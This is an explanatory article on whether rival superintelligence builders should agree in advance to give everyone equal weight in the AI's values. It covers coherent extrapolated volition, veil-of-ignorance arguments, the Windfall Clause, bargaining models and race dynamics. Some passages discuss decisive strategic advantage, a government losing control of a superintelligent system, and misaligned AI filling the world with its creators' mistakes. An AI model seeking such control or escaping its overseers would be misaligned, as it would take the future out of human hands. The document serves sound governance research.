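# Uncertainty over who will build superintelligence first as a reason to give everyone equal weight in its values

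## What would contenders be choosing, and what is a veil of ignorance?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that far surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task. Companies and governments are trying to build one, and none of them can be sure of being first. Some writers argue that, because each party has a real chance of losing, all of them should agree beforehand that the system will give everyone's values equal weight, whoever builds it. On this view, a guaranteed share of the future is better than a gamble between all of it and nothing. The argument applies the veil of ignorance, an old device of moral and political philosophy, to a contest between rivals.

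A *contender* is any developer or state with a real chance of building superintelligence first. Its *win odds* are the probability that it gets there first and can impose its own values. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the example of the United States and China, each with win odds of 50 percent. The same reasoning could apply to companies, smaller states or coalitions.

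Contenders can race, in which case the winner alone decides what the new system will do and the loser gets whatever the winner leaves. Or they can sign a *pact*, an agreement on what the AI will serve or how the parties will divide its benefits. They make this agreement before anyone knows who will win, and it applies whoever wins.

Such a pact would mainly settle the *value target*, meaning what a superintelligent AI's builders design it to pursue, including whose values count and how much. A contender that wins outright can base the target on its own ideology, citizens or shareholders. Under an *equal-weight target*, every included party counts the same, no matter who builds the system. An equal-weight target could include only the two contenders, or it could include every living person.

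The choice of target matters this much only if the winner can decide the outcome. That ability is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to override all rivals. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe an "intelligence explosion," in which early superintelligent systems quickly build more advanced ones. They write that in some scenarios the first mover's advantage could be strong enough for it to determine the whole future, but they do not estimate how likely this is. The builders must also be able to make a system pursue the target they have chosen, which is an unsolved technical problem. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned two decades ago that unless this problem is solved, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome."

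That warning comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which introduced the best-known target that includes everyone. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what humanity would jointly want if people knew more, thought longer, had more of the character they would like to have, and had grown up together for longer. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. CEV extends that idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave matters open where they diverge. Agreement depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might offset a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Equal weight in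 CEV therefore means that everyone's wishes enter on the same terms, not that everyone has the same influence on the result. The programmers get no extra weight, because they "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else." Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He later cautioned, in the online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, that CEV is far too complicated a goal for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence.

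### The veil of ignorance

A *veil of ignorance* is a device for choosing rules without knowing what position you will hold under them. The economist John Harsanyi worked out a version of it in two papers, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined an observer who compares ways of distributing income across a society. The observer knows what each position receives but not who will occupy it, and assumes an equal chance of landing in any position.

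An observer in that situation faces a lottery, so Harsanyi applied expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The utilities come from a person's preferences among gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give the example of someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. If that person is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the other two.

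Suppose one arrangement of a two-person society gives its members utilities of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. An observer with an even chance of being either person expects a utility of 6 from the unequal arrangement and 5 from the equal one, and so prefers the unequal one. In general, Harsanyi's observer ranks societies by the average utility of their members, which is a form of utilitarianism. Each member counts the same in that average, and Harsanyi thought this required no extra moral premise. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online explainer, traces this equal weighting to his stipulation of "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual."

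The philosopher John Rawls made the veil famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that the basic institutions of a society should follow the principles that free and rational people would accept from an "original position" of equality. In this hypothetical situation, people do not know their class, social status, intelligence or strength, or even what they consider a good life. Nobody can tailor the principles to their own case, and Rawls thought this symmetry made the agreement fair. He expected the parties to insist on equal basic rights and to allow economic inequality only where it benefits everyone, the worst off in particular. He also thought they would reject Harsanyi's average, largely because he and Harsanyi disagreed about how people behind a veil should treat risk.

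In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) asked how self-interested people would choose a constitution, the lasting rules under which a group will make its later decisions. Unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, these people know their own identities, property and tastes. But they cannot predict how a rule will affect them over the years, because they do not know which side of each future vote they will be on.

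The chapter titled *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* considers one such choice, how many members of a group must agree before it can act. If a few members can act for everyone, each person risks decisions that hurt him. If nearly everyone must agree, each person is safer, but bargaining becomes slow and difficult because any member can withhold consent and demand a better deal. Members who each expect to win some votes and lose others will all look for the rule that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock compare them to players discussing the rules of a game before it starts, when no player can tell which rule will help him in a particular round. Self-interest and genuine uncertainty are enough for this to work, even if nobody is impartial.

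They also explained that the reasoning fails when a dominant group already holds power and knows it, because its members would never choose on purely economic grounds to give weaker groups an equal part in government. The analysis therefore has little bearing on a society split into fixed blocs, with one clearly ahead when it chooses its rules.

An AI race is much closer to Buchanan and Tullock's situation than to Rawls's. Bostrom and colleagues observe that nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will create it, though some locations are more likely than others. Forethought describes the parties as facing a *partial veil*, meaning that their uncertainty about their future position is real but incomplete, while the uncertainty behind Rawls's veil is imagined and total. The leaders of a contender know their own values and present strength and have some idea of their rivals'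 strength, but they don't know who will win.

Rawls's agreement is fair because nobody can tailor it to their own position, whereas a contender that knows it is ahead can hold out for terms that favor it. Harsanyi's equal weights depend on equal odds. A contender with a 90 percent chance of winning that averaged over its possible futures would give those in which it wins nine times the weight of those in which it loses. Forethought accepts that the analogy is imperfect, but says that the more symmetric the parties' ignorance is, the more closely their agreements will resemble ones that maximize everyone's welfare. Once the parties learn where they stand, the terms depend on how well each would do without an agreement.

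The race also has higher stakes than constitution-making, because a decisive strategic advantage would leave the losers no later chance to win. Under a constitution, a citizen who loses one vote may win the next, and gains and losses can roughly even out over a lifetime.

### Before and after the gamble

A simple bet shows how an agreement can benefit both sides. Suppose that a coin toss will give either Ann or Ben $100 and the other $25, so each receives $62.50 on average. The figures come from an example by Forethought, which uses units of resources instead of dollars. Suppose also that both value money by its square root, so that $100 has a utility of 10, only twice the utility of $25.

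The toss then has an expected utility of 7.5 for each of them. A sure payment of $56.25 would have the same utility, because the square root of 56.25 is 7.5. That amount is their *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that a party values as much as a gamble. It is $6.25 less than the average payment because Ann and Ben are *risk averse*, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. For someone indifferent to risk, the certainty equivalent would be $62.50.

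Before the toss, they agree to pool the money and split it evenly. Each will now get $62.50 however the coin lands, with a utility of about 7.91 instead of 7.5. The deal is better for both *ex ante*, before anyone knows the winner. *Ex post*, once the winner is known, the winner is $37.50 worse off than without the deal, though neither person made a mistake by agreeing to it. The total is $125 with or without the deal, so the whole benefit comes from removing risk, and two people with no aversion to risk would gain nothing.

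The contenders also have to agree before the coin lands, because afterward a purely selfish winner has no reason to offer a split. Forethought compares this to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes the house.

### What the argument takes for granted

Extending the coin-toss example to superintelligence requires several further assumptions. One is that a single winner takes control. Forethought supposes that both powers expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal. If several projects finished close together, or if the laggards could still deter the leader, a contender who came second would still have something to bargain with, and racing would no longer be an all-or-nothing bet.

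The outcome must also be uncertain, and it helps if the contenders agree on the odds. Forethought's two powers agree that each has a 50 percent chance, but real contenders may disagree. If two rivals each believe they are the clear favorite, both will think an equal split gives them too little, although they cannot both be right.

The argument requires losing to be much worse than getting an equal share. This isn't obvious, because superintelligence might create enormous wealth. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1 percent of its national income on foreign aid could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. A contender that mostly wants its people to live well, and expects a victorious rival to be at least that generous, has much less to insure against. But a contender that wants its own values to shape the distant future may still see a comfortable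 life under someone else's values as a heavy loss.

Finally, promises have to be binding. If Ann wins the toss and refuses to hand over the $37.50, Ben can take her to court. States have no court with power over them, and the winner would have the least reason to keep the pact just when the other side depended on it. Forethought points out that the ordinary penalties for breaking a treaty, such as sanctions and a damaged reputation, would hardly matter to a state that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking it.

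## Who has argued that not knowing the winner favors equal weighting?

The argument developed over about twenty years, mostly among a few writers who built on one another's work. Yudkowsky gave an early version in 2004. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and researchers at Oxford and Forethought have since turned it into proposals for companies and governments. All of them see advantages in deciding whom superintelligence will serve before anyone has built it. But they give different reasons, which are easy to confuse because one text often contains several.

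Some arguments appeal to *impartial advice*, meaning what you would tell somebody else to do with a superintelligence if you could not recommend yourself. Others appeal to *insurance*, the idea that a sure share is better than a gamble. Still others appeal to *race reduction*, the idea that contenders have less reason to rush or fight if winning brings less power over the losers.

The impartial-advice argument persuades only someone who cares about fairness or fears making a moral mistake. The insurance argument can also persuade a selfish contender who is risk averse. The race-reduction argument can persuade even a selfish contender who doesn't mind risk, as long as racing makes a disaster more likely.

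### Advice to a rival

Yudkowsky asks his readers for advice rather than an estimate of their chances of winning. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, and asks the reader, as a third party, whether a programmer should listen to Dennis. The reader may recommend any general policy, with one restriction: "I'll delete your name from any advice you give me." A completely selfish reader would most like to own the world himself, but he can't ask for that, so his best remaining option is to advise the programmer to ignore all claims like Dennis's.

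Yudkowsky then considers what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, a question people occasionally asked him. His short answer is that they would fail at the technical problem and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He thinks well-meaning academics with the same lack of skill would do just as much harm and are far more likely to build an AI first. But he also imagines an extraordinary group of terrorists who have solved the technical problem and fear their own mistakes, yet still hold all of al-Qaeda's moral views.

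One of them proposes imagining that an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what advice would stop him from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it commands. The others object that he would never take this advice, and that he might misread the book if he did. They need advice that could rescue a person from his deepest errors, since they may be making errors just as deep. They also need a reason for him to accept it, and the best one is that he would want them to follow the same advice.

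So the terrorists can't recommend that the American include only Muslims. Yudkowsky thinks they would recommend something like CEV, extrapolated from everyone in the world and not just the American. They might worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, and so ask him to extrapolate far enough that everybody else would, they believe, see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky also asks what he would tell terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin it, and he follows that advice himself.

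Nobody in this story is unsure who will win. Uncertainty makes the exercise more than a thought experiment, because a contender that may lose has a real interest in what its rival builds. If the rival wins, the loser will wish that the rival had followed impartial advice, but will have no way of making it comply. A contender could agree that the advice is fair and still put its own values first if it won. Yudkowsky relies on conscience here, writing that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

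Forbidding names also does little to rule out special treatment. A billionaire could recommend that the AI serve people in proportion to their wealth, which names nobody but favors him enormously. Rawls saw the same problem with his original position, and ruled out what he called "rigged definite descriptions" along with proper names. Yudkowsky's terrorists avoid this problem because they look for advice that their enemy could accept, a test that does more to rule out special treatment than the rule about names does. But two enemies might still agree to count each other equally and leave out everybody else.

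### A sure share instead of a gamble

According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant part of Bostrom's book, he thought that collaboration was best begun while nobody knew who would gain most from it. But few people think the project is important at such an early stage, so he proposed starting with a norm, which he called the *common good principle*. Under this norm, people should build superintelligence for everybody's benefit and guide it by ethical ideals that are "widely shared." Stating the norm early would give it time to take hold.

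He also thought that compromise might be easier than people expect, because extra resources matter less to someone who already has plenty. But he noticed that superintelligence could weaken this effect. Rich people today can buy more entertainment than they have time to enjoy, but if wealth could buy more years of life, they might keep wanting more.

Bostrom and colleagues later added the comparison with the veil of ignorance and an explicit argument about risk. They note that for most people each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, which makes them risk averse about wealth. Such people would therefore generally benefit from an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributed some of the gains from superintelligence.

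Bostrom and colleagues think much the same is true of power. Most people, they say, would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none. On average both options give power over one life, so anyone who prefers the certain one is risk averse about power. They conclude that power should stay fairly widely spread, at least enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives. They think people with many different political views should favor more redistribution than they do today if superintelligence is coming.

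Two of these authors, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, also worked on *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggested that AI firms make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever reached about 1 percent or more of world economic output. The name comes from Bostrom's book, as O'Keefe confirmed in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*.

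Under the proposal's sample schedule, a firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A firm that made a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy might produce $268 trillion, would have to give away about $488 billion.

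O'Keefe and colleagues say that a company that signed a promise to share would win public goodwill and find it easier to recruit researchers who care about social responsibility. They also think that an extremely successful firm might otherwise face heavy taxes or expropriation, and that the promise would lower this risk. The promise therefore insures a firm to some extent, but mainly against what governments and the public might do to it if it won. It would do little for shareholders whose firm lost to a rival, apart from whatever they received as members of the public.

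Uncertainty makes the promise cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching those $5 trillion profits by 2060 and owing $488 billion every year from then on. After discounting for the low probability and the delay, they put the expected cost today at about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than the biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave that year. They warn that "the clock is ticking" because a firm that later gained a clear prospect of windfall profits would face a higher expected cost and be less likely to sign.

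The Windfall Clause differs from the coin-toss bargain between Ann and Ben, who gain from pooling because each has a serious chance of winning and of losing. It is easiest to persuade firms to accept the clause when each thinks it will probably never have to pay.

Forethought applies the insurance argument to the contenders themselves. In its main example, the United States and China agree to divide future resources while they are still unsure who would otherwise dominate. It compares this with other deals that depend on shared uncertainty, such as a farmer selling wheat at a fixed price before the harvest, and says of all such deals about superintelligence that "we make them early, or never." It also argues that outsiders have reason to welcome an agreement between the two powers, because two systems would allow comparison and competition, and because people who are unsure which moral views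 are correct should hesitate to stake the whole future on one of them.

Forethought mainly worries that the parties would decide before they were wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A government that signed away part of the future early could make a similar mistake. The uncertainty that makes the bargain possible also keeps each side from knowing what it is giving up. Forethought discusses safeguards, including limits on how much anyone can commit and rules for canceling agreements that were clearly unwise when the parties made them.

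Some writers have extended the insurance argument from contenders to whole societies. If AI changes the world enough, a well-paid professional in a rich country can't assume that her skills, her savings or even her country's position will protect her. Even if she only cares about herself, the more change she expects, the more reason she has to want a society in which a randomly chosen person can live decently. The same reasoning might lead a powerful country to treat weaker ones better.

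This extension is weaker than it seems, because people can be very uncertain about the future and still have unequal prospects. Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways wealth could be reshuffled. One is like an ordinary lottery, in which people with more tickets can expect to win more. In the other, everyone's name goes into an urn and each person draws somebody else's position. Only the urn gives rich and poor the same prospects. In the lottery, a wealthy person who wanted insurance would insist on a share that reflected the tickets she already had.

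### Less to win, less reason to rush

Bostrom also makes the race-reduction argument in his book. If several projects are close to building superintelligence and the first to finish gains a great deal, each may cut back on safety to improve its chances. He expected collaboration to make the technology safer, slow progress, and reduce the damage from conflict.

An example shows how an agreement on sharing could help. Suppose two projects are evenly matched. If both are careful, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If only one neglects safety, the chance of disaster rises to 15 percent, but that project has a 60 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster. If both neglect safety, they are evenly matched again and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Winning outright is worth 100 points, and losing is worth nothing.

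If both projects are careful, each expects 45 points. If only one neglects safety, it expects 51 and its careful rival expects 34. Each project therefore does better by neglecting safety, whatever the other does, but if both neglect it, each expects only 40. Now suppose they have signed a pact that gives each project 50 points whoever wins. If both are careful, each still expects 45. But a project that neglected safety alone would expect 42.5, because it would add to the danger without gaining anything.

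The projects in this example are risk-neutral, so insurance alone would not benefit them. The pact helps them by removing the prize that made carelessness worthwhile.

How much this matters depends on whether speed and safety conflict. In a response that *Superintelligence 28* reprints, the researcher Miles Brundage doubted that the simple race model fits the AI industry well, because customers might reward responsible companies, and systems that people use closely and often might need to be safe to be useful. *Superintelligence 28* adds that a winner also suffers if the technology destroys the world, so even a selfish project would want some safety. In the example above, though, the projects still race even though a disaster would leave both with nothing.

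Yudkowsky had a similar concern, though he wrote more about fighting than rushing. He imagined setting aside every project run by someone like Dennis, and every project too sure of itself to fear mistakes. He did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. As long as they didn't know either, he thought, "we could agree not to care." In his argument, it helps that the projects don't know whether their aims would really lead to different futures, whichever of them finished first.

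The Windfall Clause would probably do little to slow a race. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it wouldn't discourage innovation much, because it applies only to profits so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's present value. If they are right, it wouldn't discourage haste much either. They also accept that investors might prefer firms that hadn't signed, which would help less generous competitors. Forethought mentions racing mainly as a danger of temporary agreements. If two powers agreed to share resources for twenty years, each might race near the end of that period to get the strongest position for the next negotiation.

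### Who asks for equal weights?

Of these writers, only Yudkowsky asks for everyone's wishes to enter the value target on the same terms. His reasons are impartial advice and the wish to avoid a fight, rather than insurance.

Bostrom's common good principle is much looser than equal weighting. A superintelligence could benefit all of humanity and still benefit some people far more than others, or follow one group's ideas about what a good life is. He came closest to equality in his brief description of a windfall clause, under which a firm would pay its shareholders as usual up to some very high limit, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and distribute anything above that to humanity evenly or by some other universal standard. An even split would give people equal shares of the excess but no particular say in what the AI did.

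Bostrom and colleagues give a reason for sharing some of the benefits with everyone that doesn't depend on the veil. They argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to the danger of a failed superintelligence, so fairness requires that she share in the rewards if it succeeds. They don't say that her share should be equal, and their insurance argument doesn't require equal shares either, because if extra wealth quickly loses its value to people, a generous minimum provides most of the protection.

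O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the money should go equally to each country, equally to each person, or mainly to the poor. They deliberately avoid the question of who should control advanced AI, and any shares that firms donated instead of cash would carry no votes. They even suggest that a firm with a better chance of earning windfall profits might get better terms and promise to give away less, since the same promise would cost it more.

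Reducing the race doesn't require equal weights either. In the example with two projects, a pact that gave the winner 60 points and the loser 40 would also remove the incentive to neglect safety. If only one project neglected safety, it would expect 44.2 points, less than the 45 it would expect if both were careful. A 70–30 split would fail, because the careless project would then expect 45.9.

Forethought offers an even split as its main example, though not for powers whose odds are very lopsided. The two governments would divide resources, which each could then use to serve its own values. That differs from building an AI that gives equal weight to both countries' values, let alone to the values of everyone in the world.

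## When is an equal share better than a chance of winning everything?

A contender that cares only about itself will accept an equal share if it values that share at least as much as the gamble of racing. In expected utility theory, the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set the utility of losing the race to 0 and the utility of winning everything to 1. If a contender wins with probability p, its expected utility from racing is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

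Suppose instead that n contenders sign a pact to share the prize equally, whoever wins. Each is then certain to get 1/n of the prize, which has utility u(1/n). A contender accepts the pact when its probability of winning, p, is at most u(1/n). This value is its *acceptance threshold*, the highest probability of winning at which it would accept the pact rather than race.

With two contenders and a whole prize worth 1, a contender with no aversion to risk values half the prize at 0.5, so it would rather race even with a 51 percent chance of winning. If utility rises with the square root of the share, as it did for Ann and Ben, half the prize is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. A favorite with a 70 percent chance would then accept an equal pact, and its rival, with a 30 percent chance, would gain much more from it.

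With five contenders, an equal share is better for a contender without risk aversion if their chance of winning is below 20 percent, and for one with square-root utility if it is below about 45 percent. A leader with square-root utility could therefore be more than twice as likely to win as the average contender and still accept an equal share.

A government could also find its threshold without any formula, by asking itself what chance of winning everything would be exactly as good as a guaranteed half. If it answered 80 percent, its threshold would be 0.80.

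This rule assumes that everyone will keep the pact and that the prize is equally large and safe whether or not the contenders race. Dropping the safety assumption changes the answer a great deal, but it helps to understand how insurance works first.

### The 10,000-unit example

Forethought considers two great powers that each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. Both powers have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. On this scale, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 10 units 1, 100 units 2, and 10,000 units 4.

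At even odds, racing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is the utility of 100 units. Racing is therefore as good for each power as getting 100 units for certain (its certainty equivalent), although racing yields about 5,000 units on average. An even split would give each power 5,000 units for certain, fifty times its certainty equivalent.

If a power has probability p of winning, racing gives it an expected utility of 4p. An even split gives it 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.70, so it prefers the split as long as p is no more than about 0.92. The same is true of its rival, so both accept an even split when each has between about an 8 and 92 percent chance of winning.

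Forethought also calculates the *surplus*, what remains of the total after each party has received its certainty equivalent. At even odds, the two powers need 200 units between them to be as well off as if they raced, leaving a surplus of 9,800. If one power's odds are 90 percent, it needs about 3,981 units and its rival needs 2.5, leaving a surplus of about 6,016.

The wide range of acceptable odds comes mostly from the logarithm. With five such powers instead of two, each would get 2,000 units under an equal pact, and the threshold would be about 0.83. A power with an 80 percent chance of controlling everything would still accept a fifth, which a real government seems unlikely to do.

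The comparison also depends on how much the loser keeps. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the loser got nothing, a power with a 99.9 percent chance of winning would give up the race for any guaranteed share, however small. Leaving the loser one unit avoids this absurd result, but the number is arbitrary.

### How bad is losing?

The loser's fallback could be much better than 1 unit. The winner might be generous or unable to take everything, or the new technology might spread. Suppose the total is still 10,000 units, but the loser keeps 1,000 and the winner gets 9,000. The utilities of these outcomes are 3 and about 3.95, and the utility of an even split is still 3.70. That is about 73 percent of the way from the utility of losing to the utility of winning, so the threshold is about 0.73.

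| Loser keeps | Winner gets | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 316 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 995 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,899 | 0.55 |

Leaving the loser with 10 units instead of 1 lowers the threshold only a little. The threshold drops quickly only when the loser keeps a sizable part of the total. If the loser keeps 4,000 units, an even split is only slightly better than an even gamble, and a party with a 60 percent chance of winning would refuse the split.

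Logarithmic utility also implies that nobody ever has enough. A loser with 1,000 units would be a hundred times richer than it is today, but a 70 percent favorite would still give up its lead to avoid the risk of that outcome. A government that mainly wanted its people to live comfortably would need insurance less than the table implies.

A promise to share a little could therefore make equal sharing less likely. If every contender had already made a binding commitment to leave its rivals a tenth of the total, losing would be less frightening, and a strong favorite would have less reason to agree to an equal split.

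### Insurance favors a sure share, not an equal one

At even odds in the 10,000-unit example, each power would accept any guaranteed share above 100 units instead of racing. With a 99-to-1 split, the power that gets 1 percent does about as well as it would by racing, and any less lopsided split is better than racing for both. Insurance is a reason for both powers to want a guaranteed share, but it rules out almost none of the possible splits.

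A risk-averse contender will always accept a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning. A contender with a 70 percent chance would get 70 percent of the prize whoever wins, which is what it would get on average by racing, but without the risk.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, found the same thing in a model of two parties with claims to the same land. Each extra acre increases a party's output by less than the one before, so each party would rather take a share of the land equal to its chance of winning than fight for all of it. They add that there are usually many other divisions that both sides would prefer to fighting.

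An equal split is like insurance against losing everything, and it is a worse bargain for the favorite. A 70 percent favorite that agrees to split the prize equally gives up half of it 70 percent of the time, an average loss of 35 percent of the prize. It gains half of the prize the other 30 percent of the time, an average gain of 15 percent. The agreement therefore lowers its expected share from 70 percent to 50 percent. At even odds, the average loss and gain are equal, so the split is fair to both sides.

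With square-root utility, this favorite values its 70 percent chance of winning everything the same as a guaranteed 49 percent of the prize, because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. It would therefore give up at most 21 percent of the prize for full insurance. An equal split guarantees each side 50 percent, so the favorite is almost indifferent between the pact and the race. Its rival's chance is worth only a guaranteed 9 percent, so nearly all of the gain from the pact goes to the weaker side.

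Both sides would accept any deal that gave the favorite between 49 and 91 percent. Economists have several theories about where in such a range two bargainers will settle. The best known is *Nash bargaining*, which *Rational Bargaining* describes as a common assumption in applied economics. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement, as *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* explains.

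In this case, that means choosing the favorite's share x to maximize (√x − 0.7) × (√(1 − x) − 0.3), which gives about 72 percent to the favorite and 28 percent to its rival. Another approach is to give each side its certainty equivalent and divide the surplus evenly. The surplus here is 42 percent of the prize, so each side gets another 21 percentage points, and the result is exactly 70 to 30. With square-root utility, this method always gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning.

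In the 10,000-unit example, at odds of 70 to 30, Nash bargaining would give the favorite about 69 percent, but dividing the surplus evenly would give it only 53 percent. The certainty equivalents are only about 631 and 16 units, so almost all of the total is surplus, and dividing the surplus evenly comes close to dividing everything evenly. Contenders this afraid of losing might therefore arrive at nearly equal shares even if their odds were quite different, depending on how they bargained.

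If the odds are even and both sides value the prize the same way, both methods give each side half. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) studies a bargaining problem much like an evenly matched race. If the two players fail to agree, a fair coin toss decides which one chooses the outcome.

### Reasons to settle on half anyway

An equal split still has practical advantages over the other deals that both sides would accept. One is that nobody needs to know the odds. Shares based on the odds would require the contenders to agree on who is ahead and by how much, and each would gain by exaggerating its own strength.

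The same difficulty appears in research on war. Fighting is costly and risky, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that one of the main reasons they fail is that leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have an incentive to misrepresent them to get a better deal. (The other main reason is that states can't always trust each other to keep an agreement.)

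Suppose two AI contenders each believe they have a 65 percent chance of winning. If each demands a share equal to its odds, their demands add up to 130 percent of the prize. But if both have square-root utility, each would prefer a guaranteed half to a 65 percent chance of winning everything. An equal split can therefore be acceptable to both even when they are fairly overconfident, and under it neither gains by exaggerating its odds.

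An equal split may also be easier for a society to keep to. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asked which divisions are easiest to sustain as social norms when people can break a norm at some loss to themselves. The answer is an equal division of the money under some assumptions, and the Nash solution or another rule under others. This is a reason to take equal division seriously, but it doesn't show that rivals will choose it.

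A rule that ignores the odds also gives the contenders less reason to improve their own odds. In the land model, the parties decide how many of their workers to turn into soldiers, then divide the land by a rule they already expect to follow. Soldiers improve a party's chances in a fight, and so its bargaining position, but they grow no food. Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules that depend on the threat of fighting to different degrees.

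One rule gives both sides the same gain over what they would expect from fighting, so a stronger army leads directly to a better deal. Under the rule at the other extreme, each side gives up the same amount from the best deal its rival would tolerate. When the two sides were alike, both did best under this equal-sacrifice rule because they spent less on soldiers. But when the sides were very different, or the land was unimportant, no rule was best for both.

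*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* added trade between the two sides. When the gains from trade were large, at least one rule could support peace with no arms, while Nash bargaining always led to some arming.

In AI, the chips and researchers that a contender uses to look like the likely winner would be the equivalent of soldiers. If a pact's terms depended on each contender's odds of winning, the contenders would race to improve their odds before signing. An equal share fixed in advance would not give them that reason to race, though neither study tested this rule.

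Fairness doesn't determine whether the parties should get equal shares. *Rational Bargaining* suggests that an arbitrator is fair if it gives every party equal consideration, which need not make their expected outcomes equal. An arbitrator could give equal consideration to a party with a 70 percent chance of winning and to its rival, and still give the favorite a larger share.

These are all reasons to choose one acceptable deal over another, but they would not persuade a contender to accept a deal if its odds of winning were above its threshold. With square-root utility, a contender with a 72 percent chance of winning would do better by racing than by accepting half.

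### When racing endangers everyone

The comparison so far assumes that a pact doesn't affect the safety of the prize. When racing makes a catastrophe more likely, a pact can help even risk-neutral contenders, as it did in the earlier example of two projects tempted to neglect safety. Fearon makes a similar point about war, which destroys things that both sides could have divided.

Suppose that racing carries a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, and that an equal pact between two contenders cuts the chance to 10 percent. If a risk-neutral contender would win the race with probability p absent a catastrophe, it expects 0.7 × p of the prize from racing and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the pact. It does better by racing only if p is above 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64. Without the risk of catastrophe, this threshold would be 0.50. For a contender with square-root utility,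 the risk raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.91.

These figures treat a catastrophe as no worse than losing. If it is worse, the threshold rises further. If the gap between a catastrophe and an ordinary loss equals the gap between losing and winning everything, the risk-neutral contender's threshold is about 0.93. If the first gap is more than 1.25 times the second, even a contender that is certain to beat its rivals should prefer the pact.

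As with those two projects, the shares don't have to be equal. If catastrophe is no worse than losing, a risk-neutral contender with a 70 percent chance of winning would refuse a half share but accept 55 percent, and its rival would accept anything above about 23 percent.

Two papers argue on similar grounds that self-interest can favor restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race. They argue that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack to prevent its completion, and a government that lost control of it would face something stronger than its own army. Even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to overthrow the government that had won the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer restraint as long as they trusted each other to show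 it, a situation known as a *trust dilemma*.

Their payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the lone racer 0 and the other side 2, but then holding back would always be best, which contradicts their description.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will do the same, so an agreement could work even with quite imperfect inspections. But the 1 in 9 threshold depends on mutual restraint being ten times as good as a mutual race, and they chose the payoffs to illustrate the idea instead of estimating them.

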